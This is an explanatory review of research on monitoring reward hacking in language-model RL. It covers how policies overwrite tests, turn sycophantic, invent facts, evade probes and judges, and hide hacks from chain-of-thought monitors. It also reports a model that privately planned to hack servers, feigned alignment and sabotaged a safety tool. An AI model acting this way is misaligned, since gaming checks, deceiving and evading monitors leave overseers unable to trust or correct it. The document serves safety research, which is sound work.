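Suppose that a group in the run_tests() coding task has one honest success, one hack and two honest failures. The success and the hack each earn 3.5 (3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles), and each failure earns 0.5. If the monitor flags the hack and the penalty is 3.0, GRPO calculates these advantages:

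| Answer | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Hack | +1.00 | −0.58 | no update |
| Each honest failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Penalising a hack makes it less likely, while screening it out only stops training from reinforcing it. False alarms do more harm under a penalty, because training treats a wrongly flagged success as a failure and makes it less likely, whereas screening only discards it.

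If the group has no honest success, the policy learns nothing from it under either method, unless the penalty is larger than 3.0.

### A test with ten seeds and three environments

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct controlled test of these methods. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps in the coding environment, 400 in a medical chat environment and 200 in a biography-writing environment, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. No prompt encouraged the model to cheat.

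In the medical environment, each patient's message ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The policy earns 1.0 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. It learns to be sycophantic, although correct answers would earn more. In the biography environment, the reward depends on how many checkable facts the text contains, what share of them is true, and how good the writing is. The number of facts counts double, and the policy learns to invent facts.

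The probes were trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination. The main judge, Qwen3-235B, received a description of how the environment evaluates answers and a general account of reward hacking, but no mention of the loophole. This setup matches the situation of a developer who doesn't know in advance which hack will appear.

In the coding environment, a run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the policy collapsed into writing worthless answers. Every run without a monitor was hacked. With a simple penalty equal to the reward for passing, most runs were still hacked. Policies trained with the judge solved 12.7% of test problems, only slightly more than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than the untrained model.

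### When cheating pays

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones at both restraining hacks and preserving coding performance. Before training, the judge had classified 86% of a set of test answers correctly and the probe 76%.

Part of the explanation lies in what each strategy earns on average:

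hack = 3.5 − 3.0 × share of hacks flagged

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3.0 × solve rate − 3.0 × share of honest attempts flagged

A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts. The policy was solving about 35% of problems when hacking usually began to increase rapidly. At that solve rate, an honest attempt earns more reward on average (0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25) than a hack (3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8).

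Wong and colleagues stop at this comparison, but setting the two formulas equal also gives a break-even point that they did not calculate:

break-even accuracy = 1 − solve rate / 2

At a solve rate of 35%, a monitor with random errors must be more than 82.5% accurate for honest attempts to earn more reward than cheating. At a solve rate of 60%, the threshold falls to 70%. Doubling the penalty to 6.0 would lower the 82.5% threshold to about 66%.

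The formula also shows why hard problems encourage hacking. On a problem that the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average against the 90% accurate monitor, while a hack earns 0.8. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same group, describes a run in which hacks earned more than honest failures and spread, even though the simulated monitor stayed accurate. By the post's calculation, a penalty of 4.0 would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1, though it would also have penalised honest attempts more heavily when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

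By the same arithmetic, the real monitors seem to have been too weak even before the policy adapted to them. On the test answers, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 10% of honest answers. At those rates, a hack earns 1.97 and an honest attempt 1.26. The judge flagged 67% of hacks and 3.5% of honest answers, so a hack earns 1.48 and an honest attempt 1.45, which is almost the same. The judge's overall accuracy of 86% looks better because it includes the honest answers that the judge correctly did not flag.

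Low detection rates can't fully explain the results, though. Under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, a hack earns 1.40 and an honest attempt only 0.65, which favours hacking more than either real monitor does. The simulated monitor still did as well as the real ones, presumably because its errors are random and a policy can't learn to exploit them.

### Two ways past a monitor

A policy can get past a probe by writing the kinds of hacks that the probe already misjudges. It can also change its activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated these effects by running the probe on each answer twice, once with the trained network's activations and once with the original network's. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to exploit the probe's existing errors. The activations shifted later, when hacking was already common.

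This second kind of evasion is more worrying because it could also cause errors in other tools that read activations, while the text looks unchanged. The shift was largest at the network layer that the probe read, and smaller or absent elsewhere. The policy had no direct access to the probe and learned only from the penalty. Earlier research had suggested that an ordinary penalty would not be enough to cause this shift.

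With the judge, features that went along with its mistakes became more common in the hacks. In the three runs that the researchers checked with other judges, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The same answers also misled judges that had taken no part in training:

| Judge | Used in training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | −43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | −34 points |
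| Kimi K2.5 | No | −33 points |
| GLM 5.1 | No | −30 points |

The margins of error for the three unused judges are about 16 to 19 points, but the declines are large enough to show that a second language model is unreliable as a held-out signal, an evaluation that developers keep out of training to check the others. Shared errors are again the problem, and training makes it worse.

A judge's accuracy before training did not predict whether it would stay accurate during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B had nearly the same accuracy on the test answers (85% and 86%) and caught the same share of hacks (67%). But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

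The researchers also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the policy did not hack in any of them and the activations did not shift. However, developers of large models can rarely let a training run go wrong and then repeat it exactly. The probe also restrained hacking with seven new seeds, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with the general probe, so the policy was learning to evade this probe too.

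### How strongly to intervene

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty rose with the monitor's score. They measured the monitor's influence as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 steps. Greater influence correlated with fewer hacked runs (−0.65) but also, much more weakly, with a larger shift in the probe's scores (−0.24).

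When the penalty was half the reward for passing, or when the monitor flagged few hacks, the policy learned to cheat despite occasional penalties, without evading the monitor. When the penalty was instead proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for passing, the policy collapsed in 40% of runs. Nearly every serious attempt drew some penalty, so worthless answers that the probe did not penalise earned more. Li and Shi's theorem prover had a similar problem when they trained it only on a penalty for errors.

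One run shows that a monitor can get worse at catching hacks while appearing to work. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms because the policy never began to hack. By the end of training, it flagged almost nothing and the answers looked normal. But in tests on known hacks, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating.

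The policy in that run had no hacks to learn from, but false alarms alone were enough to move its activations away from what the probe detected. Training on hacks might also change whether a network represents them as deceptive at all, which would make a deception probe lose its signal without any pressure to evade it. Given the result of that run, however, this can't be the whole explanation for the shifts in activations.

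Screening avoided the shift completely when the monitor was a probe, though the policy could still exploit the probe's existing errors. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

Screening has another weakness that better detection doesn't fix. In one experiment, the researchers used the true labels to screen out every hack, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted a program as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. The training data therefore still included programs that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and programs that tried to overwrite them without success, so overwriting kept spreading. A monitor used for screening should flag any attempt to overwrite the tests, even if the attempt fails or the program also solves the problem.

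Screening can also fail by removing too much. *Steering RL Training* reports runs in which an inaccurate monitor removed more than half of the answers. The few hacks the monitor missed then dominated the updates, and cheating took over within a few steps.

### Easier problems and better monitors

The break-even formula suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, since honest work then earns more. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the coding problems. On the standard set, the untrained policy's average success rate was 20%, and hacking occurred in all ten unmonitored runs. On an easier set, where the success rate was 49%, hacking occurred in six of ten runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely delayed hacking.

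They applied these lessons to the other two environments. In the improved designs, the monitors had lower thresholds and so flagged more answers, and easier problems replaced some of the hardest ones. A more capable judge replaced the original, and probes screened answers out instead of penalising them. The table shows how the rate of hacking on test prompts changed compared with training without a monitor:

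| Environment | Monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though it was a poor detector, flagging 75% of the hacks and 48% of the honest answers on test data. Screening discarded those honest answers but didn't penalise them, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

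The biography probe had caught 68% of invented biographies in its test data, but it caught only about 30% of those that the policy wrote as hacking increased sharply. The easier prompts and the screening made this probe's result slightly worse, so these changes do not help in every case. For the judge, the lower threshold and the more capable model were both essential.

Even the best biography judge only partly restored the accuracy lost to the loophole. Without a monitor, 11% of the policy's factual claims were true by the end of training. With that judge, 32% were true, compared with 49% when the researchers trained the policy without the loophole.

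Wong and colleagues' ICML abstract says that better designs reduced hacking "from 70-100% to 0%". The November 2026 paper reports only that some designs reduced hacking to the level before training, and that no method fully prevented it without some loss of performance.

### Monitors that already know the hack

The group's earlier post reports much better results in the coding environment. A probe used as a penalty reduced hacking to 0% in all three runs, even though a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy failed to prevent hacking in one run in three. A judge used as a penalty also restrained hacking, because it flagged 85–95% of the hacks along with many honest answers.

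Several design differences can explain this. The post's runs lasted 200 steps instead of 400, which gave the policy less time to find a way past the monitor, and three seeds are too few to measure a failure that occurs in only some runs. The probe was trained on hacks from held-out problems in the same task, including the loophole it had to detect. The judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of cheating. The post's monitors therefore tested whether a developer can suppress a known hack, while the November monitors had to detect one without a description of it.

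*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested task-specific monitors. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems and pass the tests by any means necessary, in some cases letting it edit those tests. A judge labelled the attempts at cheating in about 137,000 of the resulting records, and a probe was trained to recognise them from the model's activations. The labels covered both failed and successful attempts, which mattered most when the model could edit the tests. Probes trained only on successful cheating recognised it well, but often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

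During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the probe's score. Without the penalty, 82% of passing solutions cheated. A weight of 10 reduced this to 3% and a weight of 1 reduced it to 30%, but a weight of 0.5 had no effect. At that weight, even a cheat with the maximum probe score receives a reward of 0.5, compared with 0 for an honest failure. The strong penalty also raised the share of all attempts that passed honestly from 8% to 27%, so it did not simply stop the model from passing tests.

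Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty from a simple classifier based only on which words an answer contained. By step 240 the policy had changed its wording, the classifier rated 339 of 344 cheating solutions as probably honest, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation probe, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions. A held-out signal seems to remain more useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence from the monitor used in training. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges, by contrast, read the same text as the judge they were meant to check.

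### Lie detectors in preference learning

Monitors can also influence training indirectly, by changing the labels that a reward model learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated a company whose ordinary raters prefer a lie when they don't notice it. A probe trained on a small set of expert labels looks for lies, and the company sends every flagged answer to an expert. Their dataset has about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one that contradicts information in the prompt. An unnoticed lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the average value of a lie is

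2 − 3 × share of lies detected

When Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, more than 85% of its answers were lies if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The policy had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. If the detection rate had stayed fixed, catching more than a third of lies would have been enough to remove the reward advantage of lying. The break-even figures for the coding task also assume a fixed detection rate, so they are minimum requirements for a monitor and do not guarantee honesty.

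Three factors decided whether the policy became honest or evasive:

- **The detector's accuracy.** When it caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the policy's answers were lies. The reward model then saw so few successful lies that it could not learn what they had in common.
- **The penalty for drift.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty reduced lying towards zero. With a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic.
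- **The freedom to explore.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it can't try out new lies and learn which ones succeed. With realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of its answers were lies.

These conditions may be harder to meet with stronger models. To simulate a more capable reward model, Cundy and Gleave gave one more precise information about which lies the detector had missed. The detector then had to catch about 75% of lies instead of 60% before the policy turned honest. They also doubt that developers of large reasoning models can use such strong KL penalties, since current training methods keep lowering them. DPO usually produces less capable models than training on the policy's own answers.

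Many of the evasive policies' lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so developers could have noticed them by examining the scores instead of only counting flags.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks in which a policy can cheat on tests. As Wong and colleagues summarise it, training against a probe led some policies to honesty and others to hide their cheating from the probe. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the study also found that a new probe fitted to the trained model could still separate hacked code from honest code if it learned from examples of that task, while new probes for deception in general did much worse. The network still holds the information that a program is a hack, but a general deception probe no longer finds it. Developers who use probes may therefore have to refit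 them during training on examples of the hack they are looking for, which requires someone to have found that hack first.

Evidence is mixed on whether probes fitted before training stay reliable. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites research in which such a probe stayed largely reliable even though its score was part of the reward, as long as the training algorithm could not directly calculate how to lower that score. The training algorithm could not do this in Wong and colleagues' work either, but their policies' activations still shifted.

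One way to prevent such shifts is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the policy's text. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used this design to screen out answers whose reasoning continued after the model could already have given the correct answer. On a coding benchmark, the share of answers with such padding, as measured by the probe, fell from 27% to 8%. A separate judge that never saw the probe's scores also found less padding, and at the end of training the probe still distinguished padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly.

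Padding earns no reward, however, so training gave the policy little incentive to hide it. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and policies still evaded it when lying was rewarded. Using a frozen copy stops a policy from disguising its activations, but the policy can still learn to produce text that the probe misjudges.

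## What happens when written reasoning is penalised

Many current models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can find explicit plans to cheat, such as overwriting tests. The better the monitor works, the more tempting it is to use its output in the reward to penalise such plans. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by no longer writing about it, and the second is often easier.

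### Why developers read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than that can continue only if the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. For hard enough tasks, the chain of thought therefore serves as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and often write phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

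Training can change this habit more easily than it can remove the need for working memory. Overwriting run_tests() takes a few lines of code and little planning, so whether it shows up in the reasoning depends mostly on the habit. Google's tests of its Gemini 4 Argon model fit this distinction. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

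Even so, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports.

### How a penalty can teach silence

Take the coding task from the previous section, where a hack earns 3.5, the penalty is 3.0 and the policy honestly solves 35% of problems. Suppose a monitor that reads only the reasoning flags nearly every hack the policy describes there, but few of the others:

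| Strategy | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 5% | 1.40 |
| Hack described in the reasoning | 95% | 0.65 |
| Hack not mentioned in the reasoning | 5% | 3.35 |

The penalty makes open hacks earn less reward than honest attempts. But silent hacks earn more than twice as much as honest attempts, so training reinforces any that the policy writes. Screening has the same weakness, because it removes open hacks from the update but leaves silent ones in.

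In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks where it could make the tests pass without writing the required program. A monitor detected this cheating more effectively when it could read the model's reasoning. After the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its chain of thought.

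The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports an objection from a commenter, Josh Levy, that the monitor used in training saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to change its wording. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the hack in two places. In the example above, a monitor that also read the code would need to catch 70% of silent hacks to make them worth no more than honest attempts. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the main judge read the code and caught 67% of hacks before training, but fewer as the policy adapted.

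To produce an extreme case, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass the visible tests for basic programming problems while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. They then selected a version that often cheated and hid it. This version cheated in 86.3% of its answers. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those answers and 2.9% of the rest, so it was slightly more likely to flag an answer when the model hadn't cheated.

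### Google's training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the same effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

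| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up by a relative 26% |
| Hacking-related wording | down by a relative 61% |
| Share of hacks that happened silently | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

To anyone tracking cheating through the reasoning, it would have appeared to fall by more than half, but it probably rose by about a quarter. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

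If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, and openly described ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The policy's reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so the monitor had lost much of its value but not all of it. These rates come from one small run and one comparison, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in a longer run.

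### Accidental grading in released models

Companies have made similar mistakes with models they later released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI built a system that searches training runs for this mistake and found that graders for several recent models had received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the answers.

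OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. Monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing, stayed fairly constant on a general measure. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes damage that these checks would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected answers, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. The model could learn to leave out such remarks and keep the rest of its reasoning the same, which would barely change the average scores. The review estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this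 kind. It adds that a small share of affected answers is not reassuring in itself, because even a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may involve more reinforcement learning than most experiments on the subject.

### Arguments over training on reasoning

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but it does use their findings to repair faulty training environments. Korbak and colleagues warn that even these repairs can put some pressure on the written reasoning over successive runs. If developers find and close only the loopholes that models write about exploiting, the remaining loopholes will be those that models exploit without writing about it.

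The strictest position rules out training on any tool that shows how a model reached its answer. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique", and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Others think this treats an empirical question as settled. Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that it would be a clear mistake not to find out whether such tools can help, though he doesn't know whether using them in frontier training would do more good than harm. All training optimises some approximate measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internal activity. Bronson Schoen replied that what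 matters is whether a reliable detector remains outside training. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the reasoning for hidden cheating, but one who also trains on the reasoning and the activations may have no reliable detector left.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cautiously favours more training on such signals, provided they are strong and varied. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden backdoors into code while evading monitors. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When trained against both monitors at once, the model could not use its reasoning to insert backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This supports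 combining monitors, though it also shows that a model can use its reasoning to try to persuade whoever grades it.

The effect may depend on which features of the reasoning are rewarded or penalised. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in the essay, propose that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward on it conflicts with the reward on the output. A penalty for mentioning a hack creates such a conflict if the hack still earns reward, whereas a reward for clear writing may not.

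However, some apparently harmless rewards reduce monitorability. Anwar and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-120B for shorter reasoning, but only when its answer was correct. An AI judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, because the model left out some text that a monitor needed.

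Korbak and colleagues also reject an unconditional ban. They think developers could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision made a model much better behaved.

Developers can also train models to disclose when they exploit a flawed reward. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes research at the company Scale in which some questions included a cue, such as a professor's opinion, indicating which wrong answer would earn reward. Models usually followed the cue and invented a justification. After being trained to acknowledge such cues, they still exploited them but almost always admitted it. This training exposes the flaw in the reward but doesn't fix it, and the admissions continue only if later training doesn't penalise them.

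### Keeping private reasoning out of the reward

The case for a held-out signal rests on a difference between selecting models with a test and training them to pass it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives an example in which nine out of ten training methods produce a misaligned model, one with aims its developers don't want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train each model without the test and discard those that fail, half of the models that pass are aligned:

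0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If they instead penalise failure during training, and the test is easy to circumvent, every model learns to pass and only 10% are aligned.

To get this advantage, developers would need between five and six training runs for each model they keep, because only 18% of the models pass. The advantage also depends on how well the test distinguishes aligned models from the others. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some signals are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment.

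For reasoning models, this suggests dividing process supervision by where the steps appear. A process reward model can score the derivation, code or actions that the policy submits as its work, since users need these to be sound. The private chain of thought is kept out of the reward and used as the held-out signal. This takes more than removing one penalty, because graders may be shown the reasoning by mistake. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model can also learn the reactions of human raters who see the reasoning.

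When the held-out monitor flags a hack, developers can repair the environment, return to an earlier version of the policy or abandon the run. If they use the flag as a penalty or to drop individual answers, they lose the benefit of keeping the monitor out of training.

### When training grades only the output

Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training can obscure a model's reasoning even when only the output is supervised, an effect that Redwood Research calls spillover. One reason, according to Korbak and colleagues, is that the same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer. If a policy learns not to mention cheating in its final answer, it may also stop mentioning it in its chain of thought.

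Credit assignment can add to the problem. Suppose a judge reads only the submitted program, and a policy that plans a hack openly in its reasoning also tends to describe it in the code's comments. The judge flags 80% of openly planned hacks but only 40% of silently planned ones. With the same rewards as before, an openly planned hack earns 1.1 on average and a silently planned one 2.3. Basic GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, including the reasoning, so it makes silent planning more likely even though the judge never saw the reasoning.

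Developers could apply the penalty only to the tokens of the final answer and still train the reasoning with the reward for solving the task. This would stop directly rewarding the model for leaving things out of its reasoning, but the penalty could still affect the reasoning because the same parameters produce both.

According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), reasoning can become uninformative even without pressure of this kind. Models can also inherit the problem, because companies train some of them on text written by earlier models. Redwood Research suspects that inheritance and spillover could matter more than small amounts of accidental grading. Separating shown work from private reasoning removes the most direct incentive to hide a hack, but developers still have to test whether the held-out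 reasoning reveals hacks. They can do this as Google did, by detecting hacks from the solutions alone and measuring what share the reasoning leaves out.

Anwar and colleagues propose repairing the reasoning with extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the policy writes several chains of thought, each with an output. The program then compares how likely each output is after its own reasoning and after the group's reasoning in general:

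reward = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all the group's reasoning) / length of output

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.02 after each of three others. The average of the four is 0.115, and the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.115, or about 1.25. If the policy writes the same bland plan before hacks and honest solutions, the probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The reward is calculated without a monitor, so it gives the policy no information about how to evade one.

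The reward alone might lead a policy to invent a private code that links harmless-looking phrases to particular outputs. The full method therefore limits how much the probability of an output after a given chain of thought can change. It also caps the rewards of the most informative reasoning in each group, so training concentrates on the rest. The researchers applied it to the model that they had trained to hide its cheating:

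| Version | Answers that cheat | Answers that solve the problem | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With limit on change | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, more than two-thirds of answers neither cheated nor solved the problem, and the monitor flagged a fifth of the answers that contained no hacks. With the limit, the policy solved more than four times as many problems as before. Undetected hacks fell from about 850 to 170 per 1,000 answers, mostly because the policy cheated less.

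The method applies a reward to private reasoning, so it departs from a strict version of the held-out principle. It avoids the incentive to satisfy a particular monitor, but the researchers' earlier paper shows that monitoring requires more than informative reasoning, because the monitor must also be able to interpret it. After the repair, the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining hacks.

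## Evidence from large-scale training at AI companies

AI companies train far larger models than most of the experiments so far have used, and they train them on many tasks at once. They often discover accidental loopholes in their own training environments. They publish little about how they calculate rewards, but Anthropic has twice deliberately let a model learn to cheat, and OpenAI has investigated a case in which its models cheated without such encouragement.

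### What a model learns besides the hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to hack rewards affects the rest of a model's behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary wrongdoers and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive.

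When someone asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then gave a harmless-sounding answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. This makes every hack that the evaluator wrongly passes more serious, because the hack may change the model's behaviour far outside the task where it earned the reward.

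MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several countermeasures. The table combines The Decoder's account with a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on a related experiment:

| Countermeasure | What it changes | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the hacks | Whether the model learns to hack | Prevented |
| Standard training on human preferences | Mainly behaviour in conversation | Gone in chat, still present in programming |
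| More varied safety training on human preferences | Behaviour in a wider range of situations | Reduced |
| Inoculation prompting | What the model learns from hacking | Reduced most reliably |

To prevent hacks, developers can use the combinations that earlier sections describe, such as adding a reward model's score to the test result or subtracting a monitor's penalty. Training on human preferences also uses a learned reward model, but if that model scores only conversations, a program that fakes its tests still earns full reward. The trained model can then behave well in conversations, where most people would check it, while still cheating on programming tasks.

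### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place, so hacks still earn reward during training. Developers add a sentence to the prompt telling the model that the hack is allowed, and the model generates its training answers with that sentence in the prompt. They remove the sentence when they release the model.

If the method works, it is because training reinforces a behaviour together with its context. If the prompt forbids cheating and the model cheats anyway, the update reinforces disobedience, and the model may become more disobedient elsewhere. If the prompt permits cheating, the same program counts as obedience. Consistent with this explanation, The Decoder reports that prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to much more misalignment than prompts that allowed it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as cutting the link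 between the flawed part of the reward and the model's behaviour after release.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main results with an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at hacks such as ending the program before any test ran. They trained the model with GRPO five times in each condition. After training, they averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague by inventing a legal violation.

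By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompts hacked too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance, which would be useful if developers could not control a model's later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training environments. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the scores in the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of all four runs scoring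 higher than the other five.

The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. What a model said about hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

Inoculation prompting has not always worked. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, the hacking depended on the prompt. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had to write an arithmetic expression, but could also tamper with the file that checked it. They exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time during training with an added sentence in the prompt, but almost stopped without it.

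The method's drawback is that a policy that cheats on nearly every problem learns little about solving them. It is better suited to limiting the damage from hacks that evaluators miss than to replacing the evaluators. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses the method.

It is also unclear how much hacking a model has to learn before its other behaviour changes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no misaligned behaviour on a subset of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests. But successful hacks remained very rare in all its training environments, so training had reinforced little cheating that could have generalised to other behaviour.

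### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic later studied the problem on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible imitation of a real training run at a company that made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

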